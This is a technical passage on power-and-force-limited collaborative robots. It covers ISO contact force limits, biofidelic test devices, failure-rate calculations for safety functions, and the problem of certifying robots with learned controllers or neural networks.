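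The robot's posture can change the result greatly. An outstretched arm swings easily if somebody pushes its tip sideways. If they push the tip straight towards the base, no joint can give way, and the arm feels as heavy as a post bolted to the floor. Under the standard, designers are to avoid contact in postures close to this one.

Several researchers consider the standard's estimate too cautious. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), argue that it often greatly overstates the mass and makes the speed limit "severely conservative". In the posture Kirschner and colleagues tested, the Panda's reflected mass was 2.9 kg and the standard's estimate was 5.5 kg. But Zanella and colleagues point out that the reflected mass can also exceed the estimate, in which case the standard permits too high a speed.

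Halving the 12 kg robot's mass would raise its permitted speed by 41% towards a trapped hand but by only about 2% towards a free one, because the reduced mass of the robot and free hand together is already close to the hand's own 0.6 kg.

Setting the speed with the more accurate reflected mass gave forces further from the intended value on the one arm where this was tested. Kirschner and colleagues ran four commercial arms into a device that imitates a trapped hand, at speeds that should have produced 280 N. With the standard's estimate of the mass, the forces ranged from 289 to 427 N near the centre of the arm's working area and from 228 to 292 N further out. They had the data to calculate the reflected mass only for the Panda. This raised the allowed speed from 0.40 to 0.55 m/s and the forces from 289 to 413 N at the centre and from 228 to 347 N further out.

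So the better estimate of the mass made the prediction worse, probably because the model leaves out the motors, which keep driving the arm forward until the robot detects the collision and brakes. For the Panda, the standard's overestimate of the mass seems to have roughly cancelled out this omission. Replacing the standard's estimate with the reflected mass and changing nothing else would let the robot move faster and make it less safe.

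Kirschner and colleagues also report that the formula overestimated most forces on a person's back. This result is doubtful because most of the speeds they list for those tests are well below what the formula permits for a back, and slow impacts would explain the low forces.

Svarny and colleagues made 934 measurements and found that the force at a given speed could more than double from one part of the workspace to another. For the UR10e moving down at 0.25 m/s, their fitted curve gives about 465 N at a point 52 cm from the base and 14 cm above it, and about 230 N at the same height but 89 cm from the base. The standard's formula predicts 265 N at both points, which is far too low for the first and somewhat too high for the second.

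Peak forces also fell by about 5% when Svarny and colleagues lowered the KUKA arm's torque threshold for reacting to collisions from 30 newton-metres to 10. They conclude that engineers still need to measure the forces on the actual robot. Kirschner and colleagues likewise advise against calculating forces for brief clamped contact.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose lowering the effective mass. Their controller makes the arm respond to an outside force as if it were lighter, which by the formula permits a higher speed, and they demonstrated this in simulation. But the motors would have to make the arm yield before the force peaks, which in the example of the 12 kg arm means within 20 milliseconds for a trapped hand and only 4 milliseconds for a free one.

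### Whether 250 mm/s is always safe

A simple alternative to the formula is a single speed limit low enough for every case. Thumm and colleagues report that the final draft of ISO 10218-2 has a reduced-speed mode, in which any contact counts as safe if the robot moves at less than 250 mm/s. They object that heavy robots can exceed the force limits at this speed.

The formula supports their objection. At 250 mm/s, an arm exceeds the 140 N limit for a trapped hand if its effective mass is more than 4.2 kg, and exceeds the doubled limit of 280 N above 16.7 kg. The limit for the face is 65 N and does not double, so an effective mass of about 1.1 kg is enough to exceed it even if the head is free to move. Measured forces can be higher than the formula predicts. The 465 N near the base of the UR10e was measured at this speed, although the formula gives just under 280 N for that robot.

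A speed of 250 mm/s is easier to defend for very light robots. KAN (2023), the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, described a draft of the companion standard ISO 10218-1 that creates a class of robots limited to a speed of 250 mm/s, a mass of 10 kg and a force of 50 N. A force that low is within the clamping limit for every region of the body, including the face. But this protection comes from the force limit, and an arm with the same speed and ten times the mass would not have it.

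### Contact area, soft tissue and moving people

The formula uses a force limit, but every contact also has to meet a pressure limit. If the pressure is even, the highest force it permits is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area. Zanella and colleagues conclude that increasing the contact area from one to two square centimetres doubles the permitted speed. This is true only while pressure is the stricter limit.

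At the most sensitive point of the hand, the pressure limit is 190 N/cm², which is stricter than the 140 N force limit only for contact areas below about 0.74 cm². Above that, the force limit applies regardless of area. A corner of 0.2 cm² may press on a trapped hand with only 38 N, which limits the 12 kg arm to 0.04 m/s. The force limit alone would allow almost four times that speed.

The spring is a simplification too, because real tissue does not have a single stiffness. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) analysed the impact tests from Magdeburg and found that tissue is soft at first and then stiffens, after which force rises roughly in a straight line. If the engineer sets k to the slope of the steep part, the permitted speed is lower than it needs to be, because the tissue can store more energy than the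 formula assumes. The permitted speed is too high if k is instead the peak force divided by the total compression, since the tissue then stores less energy than assumed.

Behrens and Zimmermann also found that tissue seemed softer when they pressed it slowly, so a stiffness measured that way would underestimate the force of a fast impact. The standard's stiffness values come from the same unverified survey as its force limits. Force at a given speed rises with the square root of stiffness, so if a hand were 25% stiffer than the standard assumes, the force would be only about 12% higher.

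The mass of the body part is also uncertain. The final draft of ISO 10218-2 gives 0.6 kg for the hand, 2.6 kg for the forearm and 5.6 kg for the whole arm. A relaxed hand may recoil almost on its own, but when someone leans on the hand or grips a tool with a stiff wrist, more of the arm's mass resists the impact. Using 5.6 kg instead of 0.6 kg in the formula lowers the permitted speed for the 12 kg robot from 1.35 to 0.52 m/s, even though nothing has trapped the hand.

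The v in the formula is the relative speed, so a person's own movement counts too. Thumm and colleagues assume that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact, so the relative speed never exceeds the robot's own, and they note that most similar methods do the same. But when they predict where a person could be, they allow each body part to move at up to 1.6 m/s, a figure from another safety standard. A free hand moving that fast would hit the 12 kg arm with about 330 N even if the arm were still. If the arm were moving toward the hand at its permitted 1.35 m/s, the force would be about 610 N, more than twice the limit.

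No speed limit on the robot can prevent the first of these collisions. A slower robot would reduce the force of the second, but only to the 330 N that the person's own movement causes. In practice, the formula limits the force that the robot's motion can cause when the person is still. Limiting the force of every contact would also require an assumption about how fast people move.

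## Testing an installed robot, and what happens when its motion is not fixed

Calculated forces can be wrong by more than 100 N, so somebody has to measure them on the installed robot. A review of 68 studies by Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires physical measurements and does not accept simulations or estimates in their place.

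The test covers the whole application, including the gripper, the parts it carries and the bench. The American robotics trade association warned in an earlier guide to such tests (RIA, 2018) that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box", because it is only one component of the application.

### Hitting a device instead of a hand

DGUV describes the usual procedure in its design guide. The engineer first lists the foreseeable contacts. People reach into the work area by reflex, lean in to watch, clear a jam or grab a falling part, and the arm, the tool or the workpiece can bump into them. For each contact, the engineer chooses a body region and decides whether the robot could trap it.

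The engineer then fixes a measuring device where the body part would be and lets the robot hit it. The device contains a force sensor, a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body region, and a layer of rubber or foam that imitates soft tissue. For a hand, the spring's stiffness is 75 N/mm and the layer is 7 mm of fairly hard rubber (70 on the Shore A scale). For the abdomen, the spring's stiffness is 10 N/mm and the layer is 21 mm of much softer material. At the clamping limits, the hand spring shortens by about 2 mm and the abdomen spring by 11 mm.

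If the robot cannot reach anyone's head or neck, DGUV says the 75 N/mm spring may be enough for all the other regions, because it is the stiffest spring those regions call for. Forehead contact needs a 150 N/mm spring. DGUV adds that changing the spring made little difference to the measured force in practice. That is plausible for sustained pressing, where the motors set the force, but less so for impacts, where the two-mass model predicts that replacing the 75 N/mm spring with the 25 N/mm chest spring would lower the peak by 42%. Using the 75 N/mm spring for all these regions is still safe, because a spring that is too stiff overstates the force.

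The device should record the force at least 1,000 times per second, because even very fast contacts contain frequencies up to about 100 Hz. A low-pass filter then reduces faster vibrations. DGUV specifies a Butterworth filter with a cutoff of 100 Hz and a slope of 24 dB per octave, which reduces a 200 Hz vibration to about a sixteenth of its amplitude. The engineer measures pressure with a film or sensor mat, in the same collision or a repeat.

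If a body part can move away, the engineer compares only the peak force with the transient limit. If it is trapped, the sustained force must meet the clamping limit, and any initial peak must meet the higher transient limit. A peak of 270 N on a trapped hand therefore passes if the force then drops below the clamping limit of 140 N. This is the more lenient of the two defensible readings of the 2016 document. According to Kirschner and colleagues, measuring devices apply it automatically by comparing the early peak with the transient limit whether or not the body part is trapped. An engineer who accepts the device's result may not realize they have chosen this reading.

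If a value is too high, the engineer lowers the robot's speed and force settings and tries again. If the pressure is still too high, the hardware has to change, for example with added padding or larger contact surfaces. Kirschner and colleagues needed about six trials to find the fastest speed within the limits for one contact, which took 52 minutes, including half an hour of preparation. They estimate that testing three contact points and two body regions would take 5.2 hours without pressure measurements. In their view, this makes such robots uneconomical in cells that often change.

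### What ISO/PAS 5672 adds

The 2016 document set limits but gave no specific guidance on testing, as the Belgian technology centre Sirris points out. ISO (2023) addressed this in ISO/PAS 5672, which specifies how to measure forces and pressures in contacts between people and robots. It covers the design and calibration of the measuring device, the test methods for clamping and impact, the analysis and the test report. It also includes two worked examples, one for a pick-and-place robot and one for a mobile robot that picks up goods.

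DGUV's guide has engineers fix the measuring device rigidly, even when the body part could move, so that the results are repeatable. A fixed device cannot recoil, so it measures more force than would act on a hand that is free to move. For free contact, ISO/PAS 5672 lets engineers either use a device with a movable measuring unit or convert the reading from a fixed one.

In the two-mass model, the conversion multiplies the reading by √(m_H/(m_H + m_R)). For the 12 kg robot arm and a 0.6 kg hand, the factor is 0.22. If the hand is braced so that the person's whole 5.6 kg arm resists the impact, the factor is 0.56. A 600 N reading converts to 131 N with the first factor and 338 N with the second, and only 131 N is within the 280 N limit. Hartmann and colleagues note that the conversion corrects for inertia but ignores how real tissue stiffens as it deforms. Conversion also requires a device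 that can withstand the unconverted force. Kirschner and colleagues skipped their fastest tests on the hand setting because they expected forces above the 500 N their device could take.

A movable unit avoids the conversion, but it should weigh about as much as the body part. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces (2022)* describes one that slides on drawer runners and has a moving mass of 5.3 kg. The experimenters gave it the spring and rubber layer for the back of the hand, but its moving mass is almost nine times what the standard specifies for a hand. In the model, the 12 kg arm would hit this unit with about 2.5 times the force it would exert on a free hand. Overestimating the force is the safer error, but it would make the robot much slower than necessary.

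ISO/PAS 5672 does not cover friction or shearing, and it does not explain how to identify the contacts that need testing. An engineer can usually identify them for a robot that repeats one path, but doing so is the hardest part when the robot has a learned controller.

### How far the results differ

Different measuring devices give moderately different readings for the same contact. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022), in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, tested three commercial models at IFA. They hit each one with a pendulum carrying 0.5 or 1 joule, five times per setting, and also pushed it with a linear motor. Peak forces differed between devices by about 5% on average and by up to 10%. To allow for a reading that is 10% too low, an engineer would have to aim for 126 N instead of 140 N.

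Some of the difference came from the materials. The softest layer was foam in one device and rubber in the other two, although all three layers had the same nominal hardness. The device with the foam layer also had a heavy moving part of about 1.5 kg, which made it oscillate. In fast tests with the motor, its peak forces were 10 to 25% above the steady force. Zimmermann and colleagues note that this overshoot is not dangerous but makes engineers slow the robot more than necessary.

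Very short impacts can cause the opposite error. Hartmann and colleagues cite work showing that a standard device underestimates the peak when an impact lasts less than about 10 milliseconds. In the two-mass model, the collision between the 12 kg arm and a free hand lasts about 9 milliseconds, so a movable device with the realistic mass of a hand could underestimate the peak.

Differences between laboratories may be much larger. In *Analysis of interlaboratory safety related tests*, Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021) had different laboratories perform the same test under slightly different conditions. Hartmann and colleagues cite this work as evidence that small differences in the rigidity of the test stand cause severe deviations, and say that peak forces in such comparisons often vary by hundreds of newtons. That is hard to reconcile with the 5 to 10% that Zimmermann and colleagues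 found, unless most of the variation comes from how people mount the device and set up the robot. If so, a better device would not reduce the variation much.

Pressure measurements are even less reliable. Hartmann and colleagues report that in the laboratory comparison, readings from commercial pressure sensors varied extremely when a cylindrical tool hit them. They also report that stiff films bulge under curved or sharp objects and register pressures that are not there. This is a serious weakness because, according to DGUV, pressure usually determines whether a clamped contact passes.

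Results can vary widely even in one laboratory with one device. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration (2024)* reports a sustained force of 98 ± 44 N on a measuring device, against a limit of 140 N. It concludes that its method is safe because the average is below both the limit and the force it had estimated. But if 44 N is a standard deviation and the forces are roughly normally distributed, about one contact in six would exceed the limit. The paper notes that the device is sensitive to where and at what angle the robot hits it, which may explain part of the variation.

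The contact location can matter more than the choice of device. Svarny and colleagues found that changing the location could more than double the force at a given speed.

### When nobody knows the paths in advance

DGUV allows engineers to limit testing to a few selected contacts if they have designed the application and planned its paths well. An engineer can see from a planned path where the gripper comes down on the bench, how fast it is moving and which edge of the workpiece faces the worker.

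The guide also relies on planned paths to protect people's heads. It tells designers to keep large movements away from sensitive parts of the body and to turn sharp edges away from the worker while the arm is moving. Designers can limit the space in which the arm may move, and these limits work equally well with a learned controller. But the controller might lift a part with its sharp corner towards the worker, which a limit on the arm's position would not prevent.

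DGUV asks for new measurements after a program change, and retraining surely counts as one. A company that retrains every month would need about a day of testing each time, which is manageable. The larger problem is that the measurements would not represent the robot's other contacts, even on the day of the test. The arm at the bench might come down 20 cm closer to its base than it did in the test, with its elbow in a different position and the part held by the other end.

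The engineer could instead let the controller run, pick some of its motions at random and measure the contact that each would cause. If all 300 motions in a sample complied, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of motions break the limit. But this is a claim about how often harmful contacts occur, and contact limits were meant to make such claims unnecessary.

### Measuring the worst case

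One rule in DGUV's guide suits robots whose motion is unknown, although DGUV wrote it for conventional robots. During a test, the engineer may rely only on limits that the robot enforces through safety functions, which are parts of the control system built and assessed for known reliability. The engineer must switch off any other restriction on force or speed, or assume the highest values the robot can reach. The engineer therefore cannot rely on a controller having been trained to move gently.

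Under this rule, the engineer would test the robot at the highest speed and force that its safety functions allow, in the posture and place where it hits hardest. If that contact stays within the limits, all gentler contacts should too.

Finding that posture is difficult. The reflected mass can help narrow the search, but the Panda tests showed that it does not reliably predict the force. The robot also needs a safety function that keeps it away from the outstretched postures in which the arm cannot give way.

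Assuming the worst case also makes the robot slow, because the engineer can no longer use the low speed only at a few known trapping points. A learned controller might trap a hand against any fixed surface within reach, including a crate someone has recently put down. The formula then limits the 12 kg arm to 0.15 m/s everywhere. If the arm could trap someone's face, the limit would be 0.07 m/s, and the 60 cm reach across the bench would take about nine seconds.

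Perhaps no useful robot could pass a worst-case pressure test. A robot that can pick up whatever is on the bench might carry a screwdriver with its point facing forward. The designer would have to restrict what the robot can pick up, or cover sharp tools before it handles them.

### Mapping and simulating the forces

Measuring the force across the whole workspace would let the robot move faster where it hits less hard. Svarny and colleagues did this for two arms. Kirschner and colleagues produced maps for the TM5 that show the expected force on each body region at different speeds, at two distances from the base. They intended the maps mainly for engineers choosing a starting speed, who would then check it with a few measurements. For a learned controller, the map would have to serve as the main evidence.

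A complete map could take a long time. Suppose the workspace is one metre wide, one metre deep and half a metre high, and the engineer measures a point every 10 cm. That makes about 500 points. At 52 minutes each, testing one body region in one direction would take about 435 hours, and testing six directions would take about 2,600. Automating the measurements and interpolating between points would greatly reduce this time.

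Even so, position alone does not determine the force. An arm with seven joints can reach the same point with its elbow high or low, and its effective mass differs between the two. A map made with the gripper does not cover a blow from the elbow, and a heavier part or a new collision setting would make some of the map wrong.

Simulation can cover far more postures than measurement can. In 2017 DGUV hoped that robot manufacturers' simulation tools would eventually make measurements unnecessary, but the 2025 standard accepts simulation only for finding possible points of contact. The weaknesses of current models justify this caution. In *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings* (2025), Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues reviewed 15 years of research and found too much reliance on simplified models of slow contact and too little study of brief impacts. Hartmann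 and colleagues warn that commercial simulation programs can give widely different results unless they use the same values for damping and mass distribution.

The permitted use of simulation is still valuable here. An engineer could simulate a great many postures, rank them by predicted force and measure the force in the worst few on the real robot. Ranking postures correctly requires less accuracy than predicting their forces in newtons, although a faulty model could still miss the worst one.

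### Certifying a limit instead of a path

The most promising option is to certify limits that the robot enforces whatever the controller commands. The engineer sets limits on speed, force and working space, then measures contacts at those limits to show that they comply. Simulation and force maps help the engineer choose the limits and find the contacts that need measuring. The measurements remain valid after the controller is retrained because they never depended on it. Read literally, DGUV's guide would still call for new measurements after a program change, but a manufacturer could reasonably argue that nothing that affects the force had changed.

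This only works if the limits cover everything that affects the force and pressure. A speed limit for the gripper does not necessarily restrict the elbow, and a limit that was safe with an empty gripper may be too high when the arm carries a heavy part. Fitting a sharper tool or moving a shelf next to the robot can invalidate the measurements even if the software stays the same. The safety of each contact also depends on the parts that enforce the limits, and engineers rate their reliability in dangerous failures per hour.

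## The safety functions that hold the limit, and how often they fail

A robot can stay within a contact limit in two ways. It may be physically unable to exceed the limit because its moving parts are light, its motors are weak or its surface is padded. Or it may be strong enough to exceed the limit and rely on a control system that monitors its speed, torque and position and stops it in time. Unlike the low weight of an arm, this monitoring can be lost through a fault without anybody noticing.

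### Weak robots and monitored robots

Padding reduces the force because it stores part of the collision's energy. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, the experimenters add a term for this to the standard's energy balance:

½μv² = F²/(2k) + ½·k_s·d_s²

Here k_s is the stiffness of the padding and d_s is the distance it can compress. For a commercial air-filled cover they give 3 N/mm and 16 mm, so the cover can store 0.38 J. A trapped hand can absorb only 0.13 J before the force reaches the clamping limit. With the cover, the 12 kg arm at the bench could carry 0.51 J towards the hand, which raises its permitted speed from 0.15 to 0.29 m/s.

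On a UR10e, padding alone lowered the peak force by about 40% in free contact but by only 6% on average in clamped contact. The padding also makes the robot's own sensors register the collision later, which may explain part of the difference.

Weak motors do not always protect people. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, analysed a light research arm pressing slowly on a trapped upper jaw, a bone that breaks at about 660 N. As the arm straightens, the same joint torques produce an increasing force at its tip, in theory without limit. The arm could break the jaw if it made contact within 27 cm of full stretch. A collision detector set to 5% of the maximum torque reduced this dangerous range to about 2 cm, assuming that the robot stops instantly. The designer still has to keep the arm out of that remaining range, so even a weak robot may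 need position monitoring.

Lens et al. (2012) studied fuses that limit the current to the motors. The fuses could prevent excessive clamping forces after a failure, but could not lower the impact peak without severely impairing the arm's motion.

According to DGUV, the control system of a monitored robot normally has to supervise force or torque, speed, and position. In the force-mapping tests by Svarny and colleagues, for example, the UR10e's safety settings included a tool speed of 0.75 m/s, a tool force of 120 N and a stopping time of 300 ms.

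The tool can hit harder than the 120 N setting because the robot can react to a force only after it has occurred. The figure of about 465 N near the robot's base comes from tests with this setting.

### One contact in time

Suppose the 12 kg arm comes down on the worker's hand. *Reacting to Contact* (2022) divides such a collision into impact, sensing and reaction phases. During the impact phase, the robot has no information about the contact and keeps moving as before.

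The whole peak can fall within this phase. In the two-mass model, it comes after 4 ms on a free hand and after 20 ms on a trapped one. *Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) reports that hard impacts between a robot and a head last only 4 to 10 ms.

A robot without a sensitive skin detects a collision by comparing the torques in its joints with those calculated from its motion. The calculation is never exact, so the designer sets a threshold for the difference. A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one delays detection. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots by Kinetostatic Analysis, Impedance Control* (2023) reports tests of a robot with several parallel legs, in which detection took between 9 and 58 ms with a force threshold of 12 N. Even the fastest detection would have come after the contact force on a free hand had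 peaked.

The robot then has to brake. At 0.15 m/s an arm moves 1.5 mm in 10 ms, and the tissue of a trapped hand reaches the 140 N limit after compressing by only 1.9 mm. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately and lets the brakes engage. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on and checks that the arm stays still.

A robot with a padded, pressure-sensitive cover can reduce the force of the initial impact by braking while the padding compresses. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues conclude in *Safe Robot Reflexes* that control cannot reduce this force and that a robot can meet the limits for it only by slowing down beforehand, which is too strong for a robot with such a cover. The cover on the UR10e registered a touch of about 2 N, and its 16 mm of padding takes at least 53 ms to compress at 0.3 m/s. When the cover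 triggered the robot's emergency stop, the peak in clamped contact was 56% lower than without a cover. When it triggered a gentler stop, the peak was only 10% lower, although the robot reacted about equally fast.

Soft parts of the body also give a robot some time to react. In the 2008 tests, Haddadin and colleagues drove a light robot arm into a person's chest at 0.7 m/s. The robot detected the contact in about 14 ms and kept the force below about 75 N. Without a reaction, the force would have exceeded 150 N. But when the robot hit an outstretched human arm at 1.5 m/s, its reaction did not reduce the initial peak in force.

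A designer can rarely be sure that a contact will involve a padded part of the robot or a soft part of the person. The robot therefore has to move slowly enough before contact to stay within the limit without relying on its reaction, unless measurements show that the reaction works for every possible contact. DGUV also treats speed monitoring as normally necessary for force monitoring to work, because the robot needs time to react.

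The robot's reaction affects what happens after the peak force more than it affects the peak itself. According to Vorndamme and colleagues, most real injuries, and especially deaths, come from the crushing that follows the impact. Stopping limits this crushing but can leave a hand trapped under locked joints. In the tests with the air-filled cover, the UR10e bounced back after the gentler stop, but after the emergency stop it stayed pressed against the measuring device with less than 140 N. The KUKA iiwa kept pressing with more than 140 N even with padding. DGUV requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

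### Performance levels

If safety depends on the robot's speed before contact, it also depends on the system that monitors that speed. A sensor might freeze at a low reading, or a relay that should cut the power might weld shut. Engineers call these dangerous failures because the robot keeps running without protection. They do not classify a fault that only stops the robot as dangerous.

The performance levels in ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, correspond to ranges of dangerous failures per hour.

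| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to failure at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

DGUV's guide requires performance level d and a category 3 design, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. Designers usually achieve this with two channels, each able to stop the robot alone. In the air-filled cover, for example, each pad has two microcontrollers and two sets of pressure sensors, and the pads connect to the robot through two separate safety circuits. A pump keeps the pad slightly above atmospheric pressure, so if the cover tears, the pressure falls and the robot stops.

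The 2025 standards are more flexible. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that ISO 10218-2 now gives each safety function its own default level, such as c for the emergency stop and d for reduced speed. A designer may depart from the default after a more thorough risk assessment. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, keeps level d for ordinary robots. But *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) points out that Part 1 no longer requires category 3 if the failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A manufacturer can then use a single channel with separate test equipment. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011.

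### Calculating a failure rate

Engineers do not find these rates by running robots until the monitoring fails. They calculate them from data on the components. Suppose each of two speed-monitoring channels has a sensor, a processor and a relay, with average times to dangerous failure of 100, 200 and 100 years. (These are round numbers for illustration.) Any one of the three can disable the channel, so their rates add up:

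1/100 + 1/200 + 1/100 = 1/40 per year

This gives a rate λ of 2.85 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for one channel, which on its own could reach level c at best.

With two channels, the robot loses its protection only if both fail. Suppose automatic self-tests catch 90% of dangerous faults at once and stop the robot. The other 10% stay hidden, and the robot then depends on the remaining channel for the rest of its service life T, here 20 years or 175,200 hours. Either channel can fail first, which doubles the rate, but a hidden fault exists on average for only half the service life. The two factors cancel, so the rate at which both channels fail is approximately

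λ² × 0.1 × T = (2.85 × 10⁻⁶)² × 0.1 × 175,200 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

A single cause, such as overheating or a voltage surge, can also disable both channels at once. If 2% of dangerous failures have such a cause, they add 0.02 × λ, or about 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in five million hours, which is well within level d.

The result depends heavily on the self-tests. If they caught only 60% of dangerous faults, the total would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is still level d but too high for the alternative that Ferraro and colleagues describe.

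By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need about 15 million hours without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour directly. The calculation avoids this because relays and sensors are standard parts that their makers can test in large numbers, and engineers know well how they fail. So a power-and-force-limited robot still needs a failure-rate target, but it applies to a small, well-understood part of the robot and not to the learned controller.

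### What the figure leaves out

The contact limit usually depends on several safety functions. If speed, force and position monitoring each fail at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and losing any one of them could let the robot exceed the limit, the combined rate is up to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Ferraro and colleagues describe a protective stop that needs both a level b function in the robot and a level c function in the gripper. Without exact failure rates for the two parts, the designer may claim no more than level b for the stop.

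The calculation covers only random hardware faults, not mistakes such as an installer entering the wrong payload, a limit copied from another workstation or a programming error in the monitor. The standards address these mistakes through design rules, reviews and tests, and do not assign them a rate. Such mistakes could easily occur more often than once in five million hours.

A learned controller also makes a dangerous failure of the speed monitor more likely to injure someone. A conventional program that never commands more than 0.15 m/s stays below that speed even after the monitor fails. A learned controller might try to exceed the limit many times a day, so its next fast motion after the monitor fails could hit somebody at full speed.

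### The lighter class of robots

ISO 10218-1 allows less reliable safety functions in Class I robots, which are too weak to do much harm. The limits for this class are the ones KAN described in the draft: 10 kg of moving parts, 250 mm/s and 50 N. According to Ferraro and colleagues, a robot has to meet all three through its physical capability, without help from safety functions. The safety functions of a Class I robot need only level b, which allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures as level d. All other robots, including the arm at the bench, are Class II.

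The trade is reasonable, since a failure that leads to a gentle push matters less than one that leads to a broken wrist. But the criteria do not guarantee painless contact. In the Mainz study, three quarters of the volunteers felt pain on the abdomen at 36 N or less, although Ferraro and colleagues say that 50 N is below the onset of pain for every part of the body in that study.

The force test may also miss the impact, because the standard does not clearly define the clamping force to be measured, and Ferraro and colleagues take it to mean sustained pressing. A 10 kg arm with an empty gripper mount has an effective mass of 5 kg by the standard's estimate. At 250 mm/s, the two-mass model predicts a peak force of 153 N on a trapped hand or face. That exceeds the hand's clamping limit, though not its transient limit, and is more than twice the limit for the face.

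The gripper and workpiece add to these forces. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the text of Part 1, applies the 10 kg limit only to the manipulator's own moving parts and counts everything attached to the manipulator as payload. A Class I robot could therefore carry a heavy part or a blade. The company that installs the robot still has to assess the whole application, and may need safety functions above level b.

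### Why a neural network has no such figure

A robot that can track people does not need a low speed limit everywhere, so designers have a good reason to want machine learning in a safety function. Suppose a neural network checks camera images for hands and lets the arm move fast when it finds none. If the network misses a hand, the arm may hit it too hard, so the network is part of the safety function.

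The calculation for relays does not work for this network. Its trained weights do not wear out, so they have no average time to failure. The computer running the network does have one, but it covers only hardware faults. The network will normally make the same mistake every time it gets exactly the same image, so the rate of dangerous mistakes depends on how often the images that cause them occur. That may change with the lighting or a new pair of gloves.

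Self-tests are hard to design too. A processor can check one speed sensor against another, but it has no equally simple way to check whether an image contains a hand. A second copy of the network would make the same mistakes. A separately trained network might help, but both could miss a hand in a black glove if neither was trained on images of one. The share of failures common to both channels, 2% in the example above, could be far higher, and nobody has the component data to estimate it.

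Ordinary software does not wear out either, but a speed monitor mainly has to compare two measured speeds with a limit. An engineer can specify that task completely and review the code against the specification. Nobody can write a comparable specification of what a hand looks like in an image. An engineer could run a large test to measure how often the network misses hands, but that would bring back the statistical problems that contact limits were meant to avoid.

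### Rules on learning in safety functions

IBF Solutions reports that the two parts of ISO 10218 became harmonised standards in Europe on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can presume that its robot meets the corresponding requirements of the 2006 Machinery Directive. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 1, includes a table that matches the standard's clauses to the directive's requirements. None of those requirements deals specifically with machine learning.

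The directive's successor, the EU Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It singles out safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The manufacturer may not certify these components itself and must involve an independent body. The same applies to such systems built into a machine, but the independent body then assesses only the learning system.

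The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the rule applies to a network whose parameters no longer change once the robot is on sale. A manufacturer could argue that such a network does not evolve, but a cautious one would assume that the rule applies, because the network's behaviour still comes from machine learning.

Parts of the regulation still apply to a learned controller kept outside the safety functions. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. A position limit enforced by a conventional safety function would help a manufacturer meet the movement space requirement.

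The international standards bodies have so far offered more guidance than firm requirements on functional safety and AI. In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, AI that engineers use only to develop one, and AI elsewhere in the machine. It also sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them. Some simple learned models might fit those standards fully, but a large network that interprets camera images would not. ISO and IEC have since started work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to develop this guidance further.

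Vorndamme and colleagues write that existing safety standards do not yet allow machine learning to choose a robot's reaction to a collision, because machine learning comes without safety guarantees. They instead designed a fixed set of reactions and tested each against the situations where the robot would use it.

### Keeping the learned part outside

The usual solution is to let the learned controller propose motions but give it no role in enforcing the limits. A separate safety function measures the arm's joint positions, speeds and torques and stops the arm if any of them exceeds its limit. The engineer can assume that the controller will sometimes command the worst possible motion, and does not need to know how often. Retraining the controller does not change the safety function's calculated failure rate, as long as nobody changes the safety function or its settings.

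The arm needs a low speed limit wherever it could trap a hand, because its joint sensors cannot distinguish a hand from a crate. A safety filter that adjusts the controller's commands can help the robot avoid constant stops, but the engineer cannot rely on it to keep contact within the limit unless it is built and assessed as a safety function.

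## Placing the limits around a learned controller

The arm at the bench could stay within the contact limits by never moving faster than 0.15 m/s, but every reach would then take several seconds. Researchers have therefore designed safety filters, which are programs simpler than the learned controller that engineers can analyse mathematically. A filter checks each motion the controller proposes before the command reaches the motors, and slows or stops the motion only if it could lead to harm.

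Zanella and colleagues describe a safety filter as a layer that takes a command chosen without regard to safety and returns the closest command that satisfies the safety constraints.

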